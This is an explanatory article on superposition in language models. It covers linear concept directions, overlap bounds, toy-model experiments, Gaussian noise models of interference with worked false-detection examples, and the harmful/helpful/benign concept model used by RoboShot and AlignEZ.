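# Superposition of concept directions in language models and the Gaussian noise models of their interference

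## What does it mean for concepts to share directions in a language model?

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Researchers who study large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often find that a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge corresponds to a direction in the model's internal vectors, and that adding more of that direction changes the output in the expected way. When two such directions overlap, a measurement of one concept also picks up some of the other. This is called interference. To predict what happens when they add or remove a concept, some researchers model interference as Gaussian noise, meaning random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Judging this approximation requires knowing where the overlap comes from.

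### From text to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers: they turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector that comes in. It computes an update and adds it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, the stream after layer $\ell$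 is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and the two terms in the sum are the updates from layer $k$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Since nothing in the sum disappears unless a later update cancels it, a late layer can use what an early layer put there. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found early layers placing information in small subspaces of the stream from which later layers retrieved it.

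A representation is the vector that a model computes for an input at a given layer. It has $d$ entries, and in large models $d$ is a few thousand.

The inner product $\langle h, w\rangle$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If $w$ has length 1, the inner product measures how far $h$ extends along $w$, and the vector $\langle h, w\rangle w$ is the projection of $h$ on $w$, the part of $h$ that lies along $w$. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the inner product is 3, the projection is $(3, 0)$, and the remainder $(0, 4)$ is orthogonal to $w$. For two vectors of length 1, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it also measures how much they overlap.

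### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a representation is a weighted sum of concept directions:

$$h = c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + \dots + c_n w_n.$$

Each $w_i$ is the direction for one concept, and the coefficient $c_i$ is the amount of that concept in this representation. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. The vector is a plain sum of the directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, but the model may compute the coefficients in a complicated way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the concepts are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input.

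The hypothesis rules out codes in which different values along one direction represent different concepts. The explanatory post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives a made-up example in which a small positive value along a direction means that a network has detected a cat, and a larger value means a dog. The value in such a code would not measure the strength of either concept.

There are decent reasons to expect the linear format. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, so a later layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in a single step. The first evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies of this type but under 30% on a larger test. They also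 describe a small transformer that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a representation's entries, were only 62 to 75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white ones. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers trained probes to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead. The information was stored linearly, but for a different concept from the one they had first looked for.

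The dispute over the hypothesis depends partly on which version people mean. The strong version is that all concepts are directions. Days and months are evidence against it, because language models arrange them in circles, as are numbers, which some models arrange along spirals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate many human-readable concepts fairly well. The weak version is only that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failing concept was not one of the "some". They would prefer that researchers state the claim for one concept, model, layer and dataset at a time, and ask separately whether a linear map can recover the concept and whether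 the model uses it.

Superposition requires only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) notes that a claim about how particular concepts overlap requires only those concepts to be linear.

### How many directions fit

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. To see why, suppose that the nonzero vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are orthogonal and that $a_1 w_1 + \dots + a_n w_n = 0$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $w_j$ leaves $a_j\langle w_j, w_j\rangle = 0$, so every weight $a_j$ must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and a $d$-dimensional space contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors.

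A language model has many more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, $d$. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) puts the vocabularies of language models at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, plus millions of abstract concepts, compared with a few thousand dimensions.

Things change a great deal once one accepts directions that are only nearly orthogonal. If each pair may overlap by some small fixed amount, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $d$. A classical result, the Welch bound, gives the least overlap one has to put up with. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$, the largest overlap between any two is at least

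$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.016 in the best possible arrangement, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Random directions overlap somewhat more, and the noise models start from the size of those overlaps.

Even when each pair of directions overlaps only slightly, the concepts may not be recoverable, because many small contributions can add up to a large one. Recovery depends more on how many concepts are present at once than on how many exist. Garg and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a layer can hold exponentially many concepts even if a single linear map has to read them all. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, but nearly with the square of the number active at once.

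### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest instructive case, which Shi and colleagues work through, has three concepts in a plane. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Any two of the three unit vectors have inner product $-\tfrac12$. Its absolute value, $\tfrac12$, equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions, so no other arrangement has a smaller value for the largest absolute inner product between two vectors.

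Now switch on the first concept alone, with coefficient 1. The representation is $h = w_1 = (1, 0)$. To estimate the coefficients from $h$, take its inner product with each direction in turn; such an estimate is a readout. The readout for the first concept is 1, which is right. For the second and third it is $-\tfrac12$, although neither concept is there. In general the readout for concept $i$ is

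$$\langle h, w_i\rangle = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j \langle w_j, w_i\rangle,$$

the true coefficient plus a sum over all the other concepts, each in proportion to its own coefficient and its overlap with $w_i$. That sum is the interference.

If coefficients are never negative, a negative readout cannot be a real concept, so we can set it to zero. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks, does this and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It works perfectly here as long as only one concept is on at a time.

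| Concepts switched on | Representation | Readouts of 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$ | $1, 0, 0$ |
| 1 and 2 | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$ | $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(0, 0)$ | $0, 0, 0$ | $0, 0, 0$ |

When two concepts are active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the representation is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading it can tell these two cases apart.

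### The toy-model experiments

The table shows that sharing directions can work if concepts rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would lead a network to this arrangement, using networks small enough to inspect completely.

*Toy Models of Superposition* begins with synthetic data. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ coefficients, one per concept (the paper calls concepts "features"). Each coefficient is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Real concepts seem to be sparse in this sense. For instance, most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Each concept also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much errors on that concept count.

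The network then has to squeeze the $n$ numbers through a narrow layer of $d$ dimensions and rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of concept $i$, so $h$ is the weighted sum of concept directions described by the linear representation hypothesis. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{T}$ gives the readout along every direction. The bias $b$ shifts each readout, and the ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$. The team also trained a version without the ReLU for comparison.

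A network with two dimensions and five concepts of unequal importance stored more of the concepts as sparsity increased. When all the concepts were always on, it gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Runs with 20 concepts in 5 dimensions and 80 concepts in 20 dimensions followed the same pattern. Without the ReLU, the network did not store more concepts than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

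The error formula explains the difference. Without the ReLU the error comes, roughly, to

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls when the network represents another concept. The second sum measures the interference this adds, which in a purely linear network always cancels the gain once every dimension is in use. With the ReLU, and a single concept on at full strength, each interference term becomes $I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. This is zero whenever the overlap is negative, which is why opposite pairs were so common. A slightly negative bias also makes the term zero for small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the readouts of concepts that are present.

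Concepts that occur together still interfere, but sparsity makes this rare. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two on-off concepts stored in one dimension, one pointing left and the other right. Each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The ReLU readout fails only when both are on, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. A network that stores one concept and always outputs zero for the other has an expected error of $p$. If each concept is on 5% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The two strategies have equal error at $p = \tfrac12$. A linear readout gets none of this benefit, because it leaves at least half the variance of each concept unexplained for any $p$. The reduction in error therefore depends on the ReLU as much as on sparsity, which matters for any method that reads or edits a representation with inner products alone.

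Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two concepts and only one dimension to represent them, varying the importance of the second concept and how often both occurred. Depending on these settings, the second concept was ignored, shared the dimension with the first, or had the dimension to itself. The outcome changed abruptly at the settings where the best arrangement switches from one to another.

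They then moved to 400 equally important concepts in 30 dimensions and asked what fraction of a dimension each one got. Their measure is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees it gives $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, or two dimensions split three ways. Instead of spreading out evenly, the values in the trained networks bunched at a few fractions, and each fraction belonged to a shape: $\tfrac12$ for opposite pairs, $\tfrac23$ for triangles, $\tfrac34$ for tetrahedra, $\tfrac25$ for pentagons and $\tfrac38$ for square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted. The shapes sat in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so that each concept interfered with only a handful of others.

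The team was wary of this result. They suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of the setup, and wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their caution looks justified. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different training objective tends to form one large shared block rather than small polyhedra. In real language models, related concepts form circles and clusters instead, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) traces to concepts that tend to occur together.

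### Polysemantic neurons are something else

Much of the early interest in superposition came from the puzzle of why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. A neuron here is a single coordinate of a layer that applies a function such as the ReLU to each coordinate separately. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons because a layer that stores more concepts than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each one.

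A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts are stored on separate neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions are still orthogonal and the concepts don't interfere. This is because polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while rotation doesn't change the overlap between directions. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared in networks with more than enough neurons to give each concept its own. The random starting weights happened to push several concepts towards the same neuron, and training did not separate them.

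The notion hardly applies in the residual stream. Layer normalisation aside, no function acts on the stream's coordinates one by one, so we have no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent anything. Concept directions can still overlap there, as they can elsewhere. Shi and colleagues therefore prefer a definition that doesn't refer to neurons, under which concepts are in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can still recover all of them to a stated accuracy.

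### What researchers have shown in trained language models

By that standard the case for large language models is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Part of the case is a counting argument. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and represents them all linearly, some of their directions must overlap. But the concepts are hard to count because nobody has a list of them.

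Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild a representation from a few entries in a very long list of candidate directions. They have found many interpretable directions, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. But researchers choose the length of the list, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. More troublingly, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, in work by Korznikov and others that Shi and colleagues cite.

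Individual neurons provide suggestive evidence of superposition. In a 2023 study that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and others looked at how the Pythia language models detect compound words. Individual neurons in early layers responded to a target compound but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers observed. They took this as a sign of superposition, but did not try to show that the layer held more recoverable concepts than neurons.

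The number of vectors sharing the space is certain only at the model's output, where each token in the vocabulary has its own. There are tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so these vectors have to overlap. Liu and others (2025; also described by Shi and colleagues) treated each token as a concept and argued that, if interference limits a model's performance, its error should be proportional to one over its width. They estimated an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for a set of openly available language models, reasonably close to the predicted 1, although other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. They did not measure the intermediate layers, where reading and editing concepts works best in the studies that Lee and colleagues collect.

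## Why is interference modelled as Gaussian noise?

Interference is a fixed number for a given network and input. Calculating it requires every concept direction and every coefficient, and nobody has a complete set of either for a language model. A million concepts have about 500 billion pairwise overlaps. A noise model replaces the unknown sum with a random number of the same typical size. Elhage and colleagues called interference "noise", in quotation marks. Later papers modelled it as literal noise with a specified distribution.

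### The normal distribution

A quantity has a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ if its probability density is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root $\sigma$, the standard deviation, gives the typical distance. About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. About one draw in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and almost none are more than eight above it.

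The mean and variance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so a modeller has only two numbers to find. The sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

### How much two random directions overlap

Suppose that $w$ is a fixed vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and $v$ is a random one, with every direction equally likely. Rotating both vectors together leaves their inner product unchanged, so we can rotate them until $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The inner product is then just the first entry of $v$. Its mean is zero, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely. Its variance follows from the length of $v$:

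$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2 = 1.$$

The entries of a random unit vector all have the same distribution and their squares sum to 1, so each squared entry averages $1/d$. Two random directions therefore have an inner product with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is $1/64$, or about 0.016.

A trained network can barely improve on random directions in terms of mean squared overlap. A bound on the total squared overlap that Shi and colleagues give implies that the mean cannot fall below the square of the Welch bound. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.4% below the random value of $1/d$.

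### From one overlap to many

The interference on concept $i$ is $\sum_{j\neq i} c_j\langle w_j, w_i\rangle$. To find its variance, square the sum and take the average. The square contains a term $c_j^2\langle w_j, w_i\rangle^2$ for each concept and a cross term $c_j c_k\langle w_j, w_i\rangle\langle w_k, w_i\rangle$ for each pair. If the directions are independent, each overlap in a cross term is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the other one is, so the cross terms average zero. What remains is

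$$\text{variance of the interference} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\neq i} c_j^2.$$

When $s$ other concepts are active, each with coefficient 1, the interference has variance $s/d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{s/d}$. Inactive concepts contribute nothing, however many the network stores. Because the contributions partly cancel, quadrupling the number of active concepts only doubles the standard deviation.

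If the coefficients vary, the variance becomes $s$ times the average squared coefficient, divided by $d$. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses this formula for Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with the minimum mean squared overlap in place of $1/d$.

### Why the sum is nearly Gaussian

Nothing so far has required the interference to be Gaussian. The usual justification for a Gaussian model is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent random quantities is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each, provided that no small group of them dominates the sum. More precisely, the share of the total variance that comes from unusually large single terms must shrink to zero as the number of terms grows (the Lindeberg condition).

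Interference can be close to Gaussian even though the coefficient of a sparse concept, which is zero on almost every input, is not. The noise model describes a sum over all the active concepts, and the shapes of the individual distributions have little effect on the shape of the sum. Random directions also help, because in high dimensions the overlap between two of them is already close to normally distributed, and multiplying it by a fixed coefficient changes only the scale.

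Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound that doesn't rely on the approximation. The proof assumes independent random directions and coefficients between $-1$ and 1, and has four steps:

1. Each even power of an overlap has an average no larger than it would have for a normal quantity with variance $1/d$, and the odd powers average zero.
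2. It follows that $e^{\lambda U}$, where $U$ is the overlap and $\lambda$ any number, averages at most $e^{\lambda^2/2d}$.
3. For independent contributions these averages multiply, which gives at most $e^{\lambda^2 s/2d}$ for the whole sum.
4. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, turns this into a limit on large interference. The best choice of $\lambda$ gives

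$$P(|\text{interference}| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-dt^2/2s}.$$

The exponent is the same as in the normal density with variance $s/d$. Large interference between random directions is therefore about as rare as the Gaussian model predicts, even when only one other concept is active.

Vompa also checked the Gaussian approximation by simulation. The runs had 512 to 4,096 concepts, 2 to 24 of them active, in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. A trial failed if any readout was off by more than a set tolerance. The predicted failure rate was closer to the observed rate when failures were rarer. The simulated directions were random, as the theorem assumes, so the simulations test the mathematics, not its connection to language models, which Vompa calls speculative.

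### Counting false detections

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million concepts, each either off (coefficient 0) or on (coefficient 1). We can decide which concepts are on by checking whether each one's readout exceeds 0.5. Edmonds (2024) points out in an unpublished note, *Random Superposition*, that this rule makes no mistakes as long as the interference in every readout stays below one half.

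When a concept is absent, its readout is only interference, with standard deviation $\sqrt{s/4096}$. The expected number of false detections is about a million times the probability that a normal draw with this standard deviation exceeds 0.5.

| Active concepts | Standard deviation | Threshold in standard deviations | Expected false detections | Active concepts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0625 | 8 | practically 0 | 16 |
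| 64 | 0.125 | 4 | about 32 | 64 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 2 | about 23,000 | about 250 |

With 64 active concepts, two thirds of the detections are correct. With 256, only about 1% are, although the rule still detects nearly every active concept. The noise is almost the same for active and inactive concepts, but there are far more inactive concepts that the rule can detect by mistake.

The expected number of false detections stays below one if at most about 45 of the million concepts are active. With a billion concepts, this limit falls only to about 28. Vompa's bound is more conservative because it holds without any approximation. For a million concepts, it guarantees with 99% probability that every readout is within 0.5 of its true value when up to 26 concepts are active.

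Rescaling the representation does not help. As Vompa notes, normalisation multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so the threshold would have to scale with them.

### Typical interference and the worst case

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which often comes up in discussions of superposition, concerns a different quantity, the largest overlap between any two directions. It states that one can map any $n$ points into a space whose dimension is proportional to $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ while changing every distance between them by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Applied to perpendicular unit vectors, it gives the exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions mentioned earlier, and so limits how much any two of them overlap.

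Edmonds derives a limit of this kind for random directions. An overlap has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so the chance that a given pair exceeds $c$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-c^2/2}$ or less. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs. Setting $c = \sqrt{4\ln n}$ makes the chance for each pair small enough that probably none of them exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln n}{d}}.$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is 0.116, more than seven times the typical overlap of 0.016. The ratio is smaller for a single concept and its closest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for sparse autoencoders with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, a concept's largest overlap is about 0.15, roughly four times the typical value. That is more than a concept's largest overlap would be among trillions of concepts at the width of a modern language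 model.

Using the largest overlap as the noise from each active concept overstates the typical interference, because it assumes that every active concept has that overlap with the target and that all the overlaps are positive. Under that assumption, five active concepts would produce $5\times 0.116 = 0.58$ and break the detection rule, whereas the typical calculation allows about 45. In Edmonds's terms, the error grows in proportion to $s$ in the worst case but to $\sqrt s$ in the typical one.

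The worst case is still possible. Under the random model, the 16 concepts out of the million whose directions overlap most with a given absent concept have an average overlap with it of about 0.069. An input that contains exactly those 16 gives the absent concept a readout of about 1.1, which is more than it would have if it were present alone. For 16 concepts chosen at random, a readout this large would be more than 17 standard deviations from the mean.

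The two cases require different numbers of dimensions. Vompa fixes the set of active concepts before drawing the directions, and finds that a dimension proportional to $s\ln n$ is enough. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the required dimension grows nearly quadratically because one set of directions and one linear readout have to work for every combination of $s$ concepts. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the representation avoid this growth even in that setting. Real text doesn't fit either case exactly, because the concepts in a sentence are not drawn at random or chosen by an adversary.

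### Where the randomness comes from

Two papers can both say that interference is Gaussian and mean different things by it, because the formula leaves open what is random.

In Vompa's theorem, the concept directions are random, and the coefficients can have any distribution within their limits as long as they don't depend on the directions. The randomness represents ignorance of how a network has arranged its concepts. But a trained network has only one arrangement, so the probabilities describe what would happen across many imaginary networks. Within a single network, the same input produces the same interference each time, so rerunning it won't average the error away.

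**The coefficients of the input.** Here the directions stay fixed and the noise comes from the variety of inputs. If the coefficients are independent, the variance on concept $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\neq i} \text{Var}(c_j)\,\langle w_j, w_i\rangle^2.$$

For many on-off concepts that are rarely on, with a mean squared overlap of $1/d$, this again comes to about $s/d$, where $s$ is now the average number active. The mean may not be zero, because coefficients that are never negative can shift a readout consistently up or down. Guo and colleagues set it to zero because the network's bias can cancel a constant shift.

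*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) goes further by making each coefficient Gaussian. Steering means changing a model's output by editing its representations, and the paper compares representations from two classes of input. Within each class, every concept has its own mean and variance, and the coefficients are independent. The readout is then exactly Gaussian, without the central limit theorem. The paper describes this as a deliberate relaxation of sparse superposition that makes it possible to ask whether a concept varies more in one class than in the other. The independence assumption keeps such differences separate from changes in how concepts vary together. This noise model is less realistic, however, because a Gaussian coefficient is practically never zero, which removes the sparsity that makes sharing directions worthwhile.

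**The errors of an estimated direction.** Researchers don't know the true direction of a concept and have to compute one, for example from the difference between representations of contrasting texts. Shi and colleagues write the readout along such a direction $v$ as

$$\langle h, v\rangle = c_i\langle w_i, v\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} c_j\langle w_j, v\rangle,$$

plus a remainder for anything in the representation that the concepts don't explain. The sum can be nonzero even when the concept directions are perfectly orthogonal. Suppose that they are, and that the estimate is $v = w_i + \sum_{j\neq i} e_j w_j$, where the errors $e_j$ are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The unwanted part of the readout is $\sum_{j\neq i} c_j e_j$, whose variance is $\tau^2\sum_{j\neq i} c_j^2$. Setting $\tau^2 = 1/d$ gives the same variance as random overlapping directions.

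If $v$ is an average over independent examples, the estimation noise $\tau^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of examples. More data does not reduce the interference from overlaps between the true directions. In the model that divides concepts into harmful, helpful and benign, the noise is in the estimate and the concepts are assumed to be orthogonal, so a good fit would not show that superposition caused the noise.

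### What the assumption makes easy

Modellers get much the same simplifications wherever they put the randomness. A single variance replaces billions of overlaps between concept directions. Assuming that the interference terms are independent and have mean zero removes the cross terms from the average squared interference. With 64 active concepts, this removes 4,032 cross terms (counting each pair in both orders) and leaves 64 squares. Averages that would otherwise require a simulation often have a formula.

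Guo and colleagues give a good example. They wanted the average error of a toy network with a ReLU and a bias, but the exact distribution of overlaps in a trained network was mathematically intractable. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a bias that subtracts $\beta\sigma$ from each readout, the average squared output for an absent concept is

$$\sigma^2\left[(1+\beta^2)\,Q(\beta) - \beta\,\phi(\beta)\right],$$

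where $\phi$ is the normal density with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Q(\beta)$ is the chance that a draw from it exceeds $\beta$. With no bias this is $\sigma^2/2$. With a bias of three standard deviations it is only about $0.0002\,\sigma^2$. Since the bias also shrinks the readouts of concepts that are present, $\beta$ has a best value. When few concepts are active, it approaches $\sqrt{2\ln(n/s)}$, which is about 3.3 for 10,000 concepts with 50 active on average.

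Guo and colleagues use the Gaussian assumption to predict how wide a network must be before representing every concept gives the smallest error. This critical width grows roughly as $s\ln(n/s)$. In narrower networks, interference is so strong that leaving some concepts out gives a smaller error. Toy networks trained on 10,000 concepts showed the predicted transition, and their errors followed the calculated curve closely. The assumption therefore gave accurate predictions, at least for artificial data with independent concepts.

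When some concepts were more common than others, the frequent ones took up more of the space in the trained networks and received less interference. The basic calculation uses a single variance for all represented concepts, so it did not account for the resulting reduction in error.

### When the approximation fails

A poor fit matters when counting rare events, such as false detections, and when taking averages after a ReLU. The shape of the distribution does not affect the average squared error of a linear readout, because Shi and colleagues' formula for this error requires only the variances of the coefficients and their covariances, which measure how they vary together.

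One reason interference may not be Gaussian is that too few concepts are active. Suppose concepts activate independently and one is active on average. Then 37% of inputs contain no active concepts and produce exactly zero interference, while interference on the other inputs has a higher variance than the average over all inputs. The distribution therefore has a taller peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance.

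Kurtosis puts a number on this. It is the average fourth power of a quantity with mean zero, divided by the square of its average second power, and for a Gaussian it equals 3. When many rare concepts switch on independently and their directions are random, the interference across inputs has a kurtosis of about

$$3\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the average number active and $\kappa$ is the average fourth power of an active coefficient divided by the square of its average second power. If every active coefficient is 1, then $\kappa = 1$. One active concept on average gives a kurtosis of 6, and 64 give 3.05. Even that small excess affects the tails. In the detection example, letting the number of active concepts vary around 64 raises the expected number of false detections from 32 to about 45.

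Heavy-tailed coefficients make $\kappa$ larger. It is 1.8 if active coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 6 if they follow an exponential distribution. The exponential case therefore needs six times as many active concepts as the on-off case for an equally good fit. If the coefficients had infinite variance, the ordinary central limit theorem would not apply.

A single dominant coefficient causes systematic errors even when many concepts are active. If one concept has coefficient 10 and 63 others have coefficient 1, the large one accounts for 61% of the total variance. It alone pushes the readout above the detection threshold for every concept whose overlap with it exceeds 0.05. In the example network, that is nearly 700 of the million concepts, and they are the same ones whenever the dominant concept appears.

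Vompa fitted sparse autoencoders to one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B and found that the coefficients fell off steeply from a few extreme values. An image model had a flatter distribution. The autoencoder that best isolated the extreme values favours steeply falling coefficients, so the method may account for part of the pattern.

Dependence between concepts can do the most damage, because it brings back the cross terms. For any fixed representation $h$, the readout along an unrelated random direction has variance $\lVert h\rVert^2/d$, where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of $h$. If 64 active concepts have orthogonal directions, the squared length is 64. If the average pairwise overlap between their directions is 0.05, the squared length is $64 + 64\times 63\times 0.05$, or about 266. The standard deviation of the noise then doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, and the expected number of false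 detections rises from 32 to about 25,000.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* limits the noise description to sparse, weakly correlated concepts, and shows that a network can arrange the directions of correlated concepts so that their interference improves the readout. Trained directions are also not independent of one another. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian model ignores the fine structure of the arrangement and overestimates how much noise passes through the ReLU, presumably because training reduces the large positive overlaps, whose interference a ReLU cannot remove.

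## How does the harmful, helpful and benign model describe a representation?

A group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison built a model that sorts concepts into harmful, helpful and benign. The model is meant to explain two methods for editing representations, RoboShot for image and text classifiers and AlignEZ for language models. Both methods estimate directions that hurt or help a task, then subtract the harmful directions from a representation and amplify the helpful ones.

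### Classifying by inner products

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboShot for models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which maps images and texts into the same vector space. To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user embeds a short text for each class, such as "a landbird" and "a waterbird", and picks the class whose vector has the largest inner product with the photograph's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on labelled examples of the task.

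The method may classify a landbird photographed over a lake as a waterbird. This known weakness arises because photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so the vector for "waterbird" also partly represents water.

To analyse such errors, the paper assumes $k$ concept directions $z_1, \dots, z_k$ that are orthonormal, meaning that they are mutually orthogonal and have length 1. The image vector is $x = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$ and the vector for a class is $c = \sum_i \beta_i z_i$. Their inner product is

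$$\langle x, c\rangle = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\beta_j\langle z_i, z_j\rangle = \sum_i \alpha_i\beta_i,$$

since $\langle z_i, z_j\rangle$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Every concept therefore makes its own separate contribution to the score. In a choice between two classes, concept $i$ contributes $\alpha_i(\beta_{i,1} - \beta_{i,0})$ to the difference between the scores, so it matters only if it is present in the image and the two class vectors contain different amounts of it.

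The paper then splits the sum into three groups, with $S$ harmful, $R$ helpful and $B$ benign concepts:

$$x = \sum_{s}\alpha_s z_s + \sum_{r}\alpha_r z_r + \sum_{b}\alpha_b z_b.$$

The concepts are numbered with the $S$ harmful ones first, then the $R$ helpful ones, then the $B$ benign ones, and the indices $s$, $r$ and $b$ run over these three groups. ($S$ is a count here, not a measure of sparsity.) In the bird task, the background is harmful, the bird's own features are helpful, and anything else, such as the time of day, might be benign.

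An estimated direction has the same kind of expansion. If $v_t$ is meant to capture concept $t$, then

$$v_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_{i,t}\, z_i,$$

where $\gamma_{t,t}$ is the target coefficient and all the other coefficients are errors.

RoboShot removes a harmful direction by subtracting the projection of $x$ on it, and boosts a helpful one by adding the projection again:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\langle x, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\langle x, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v.$$

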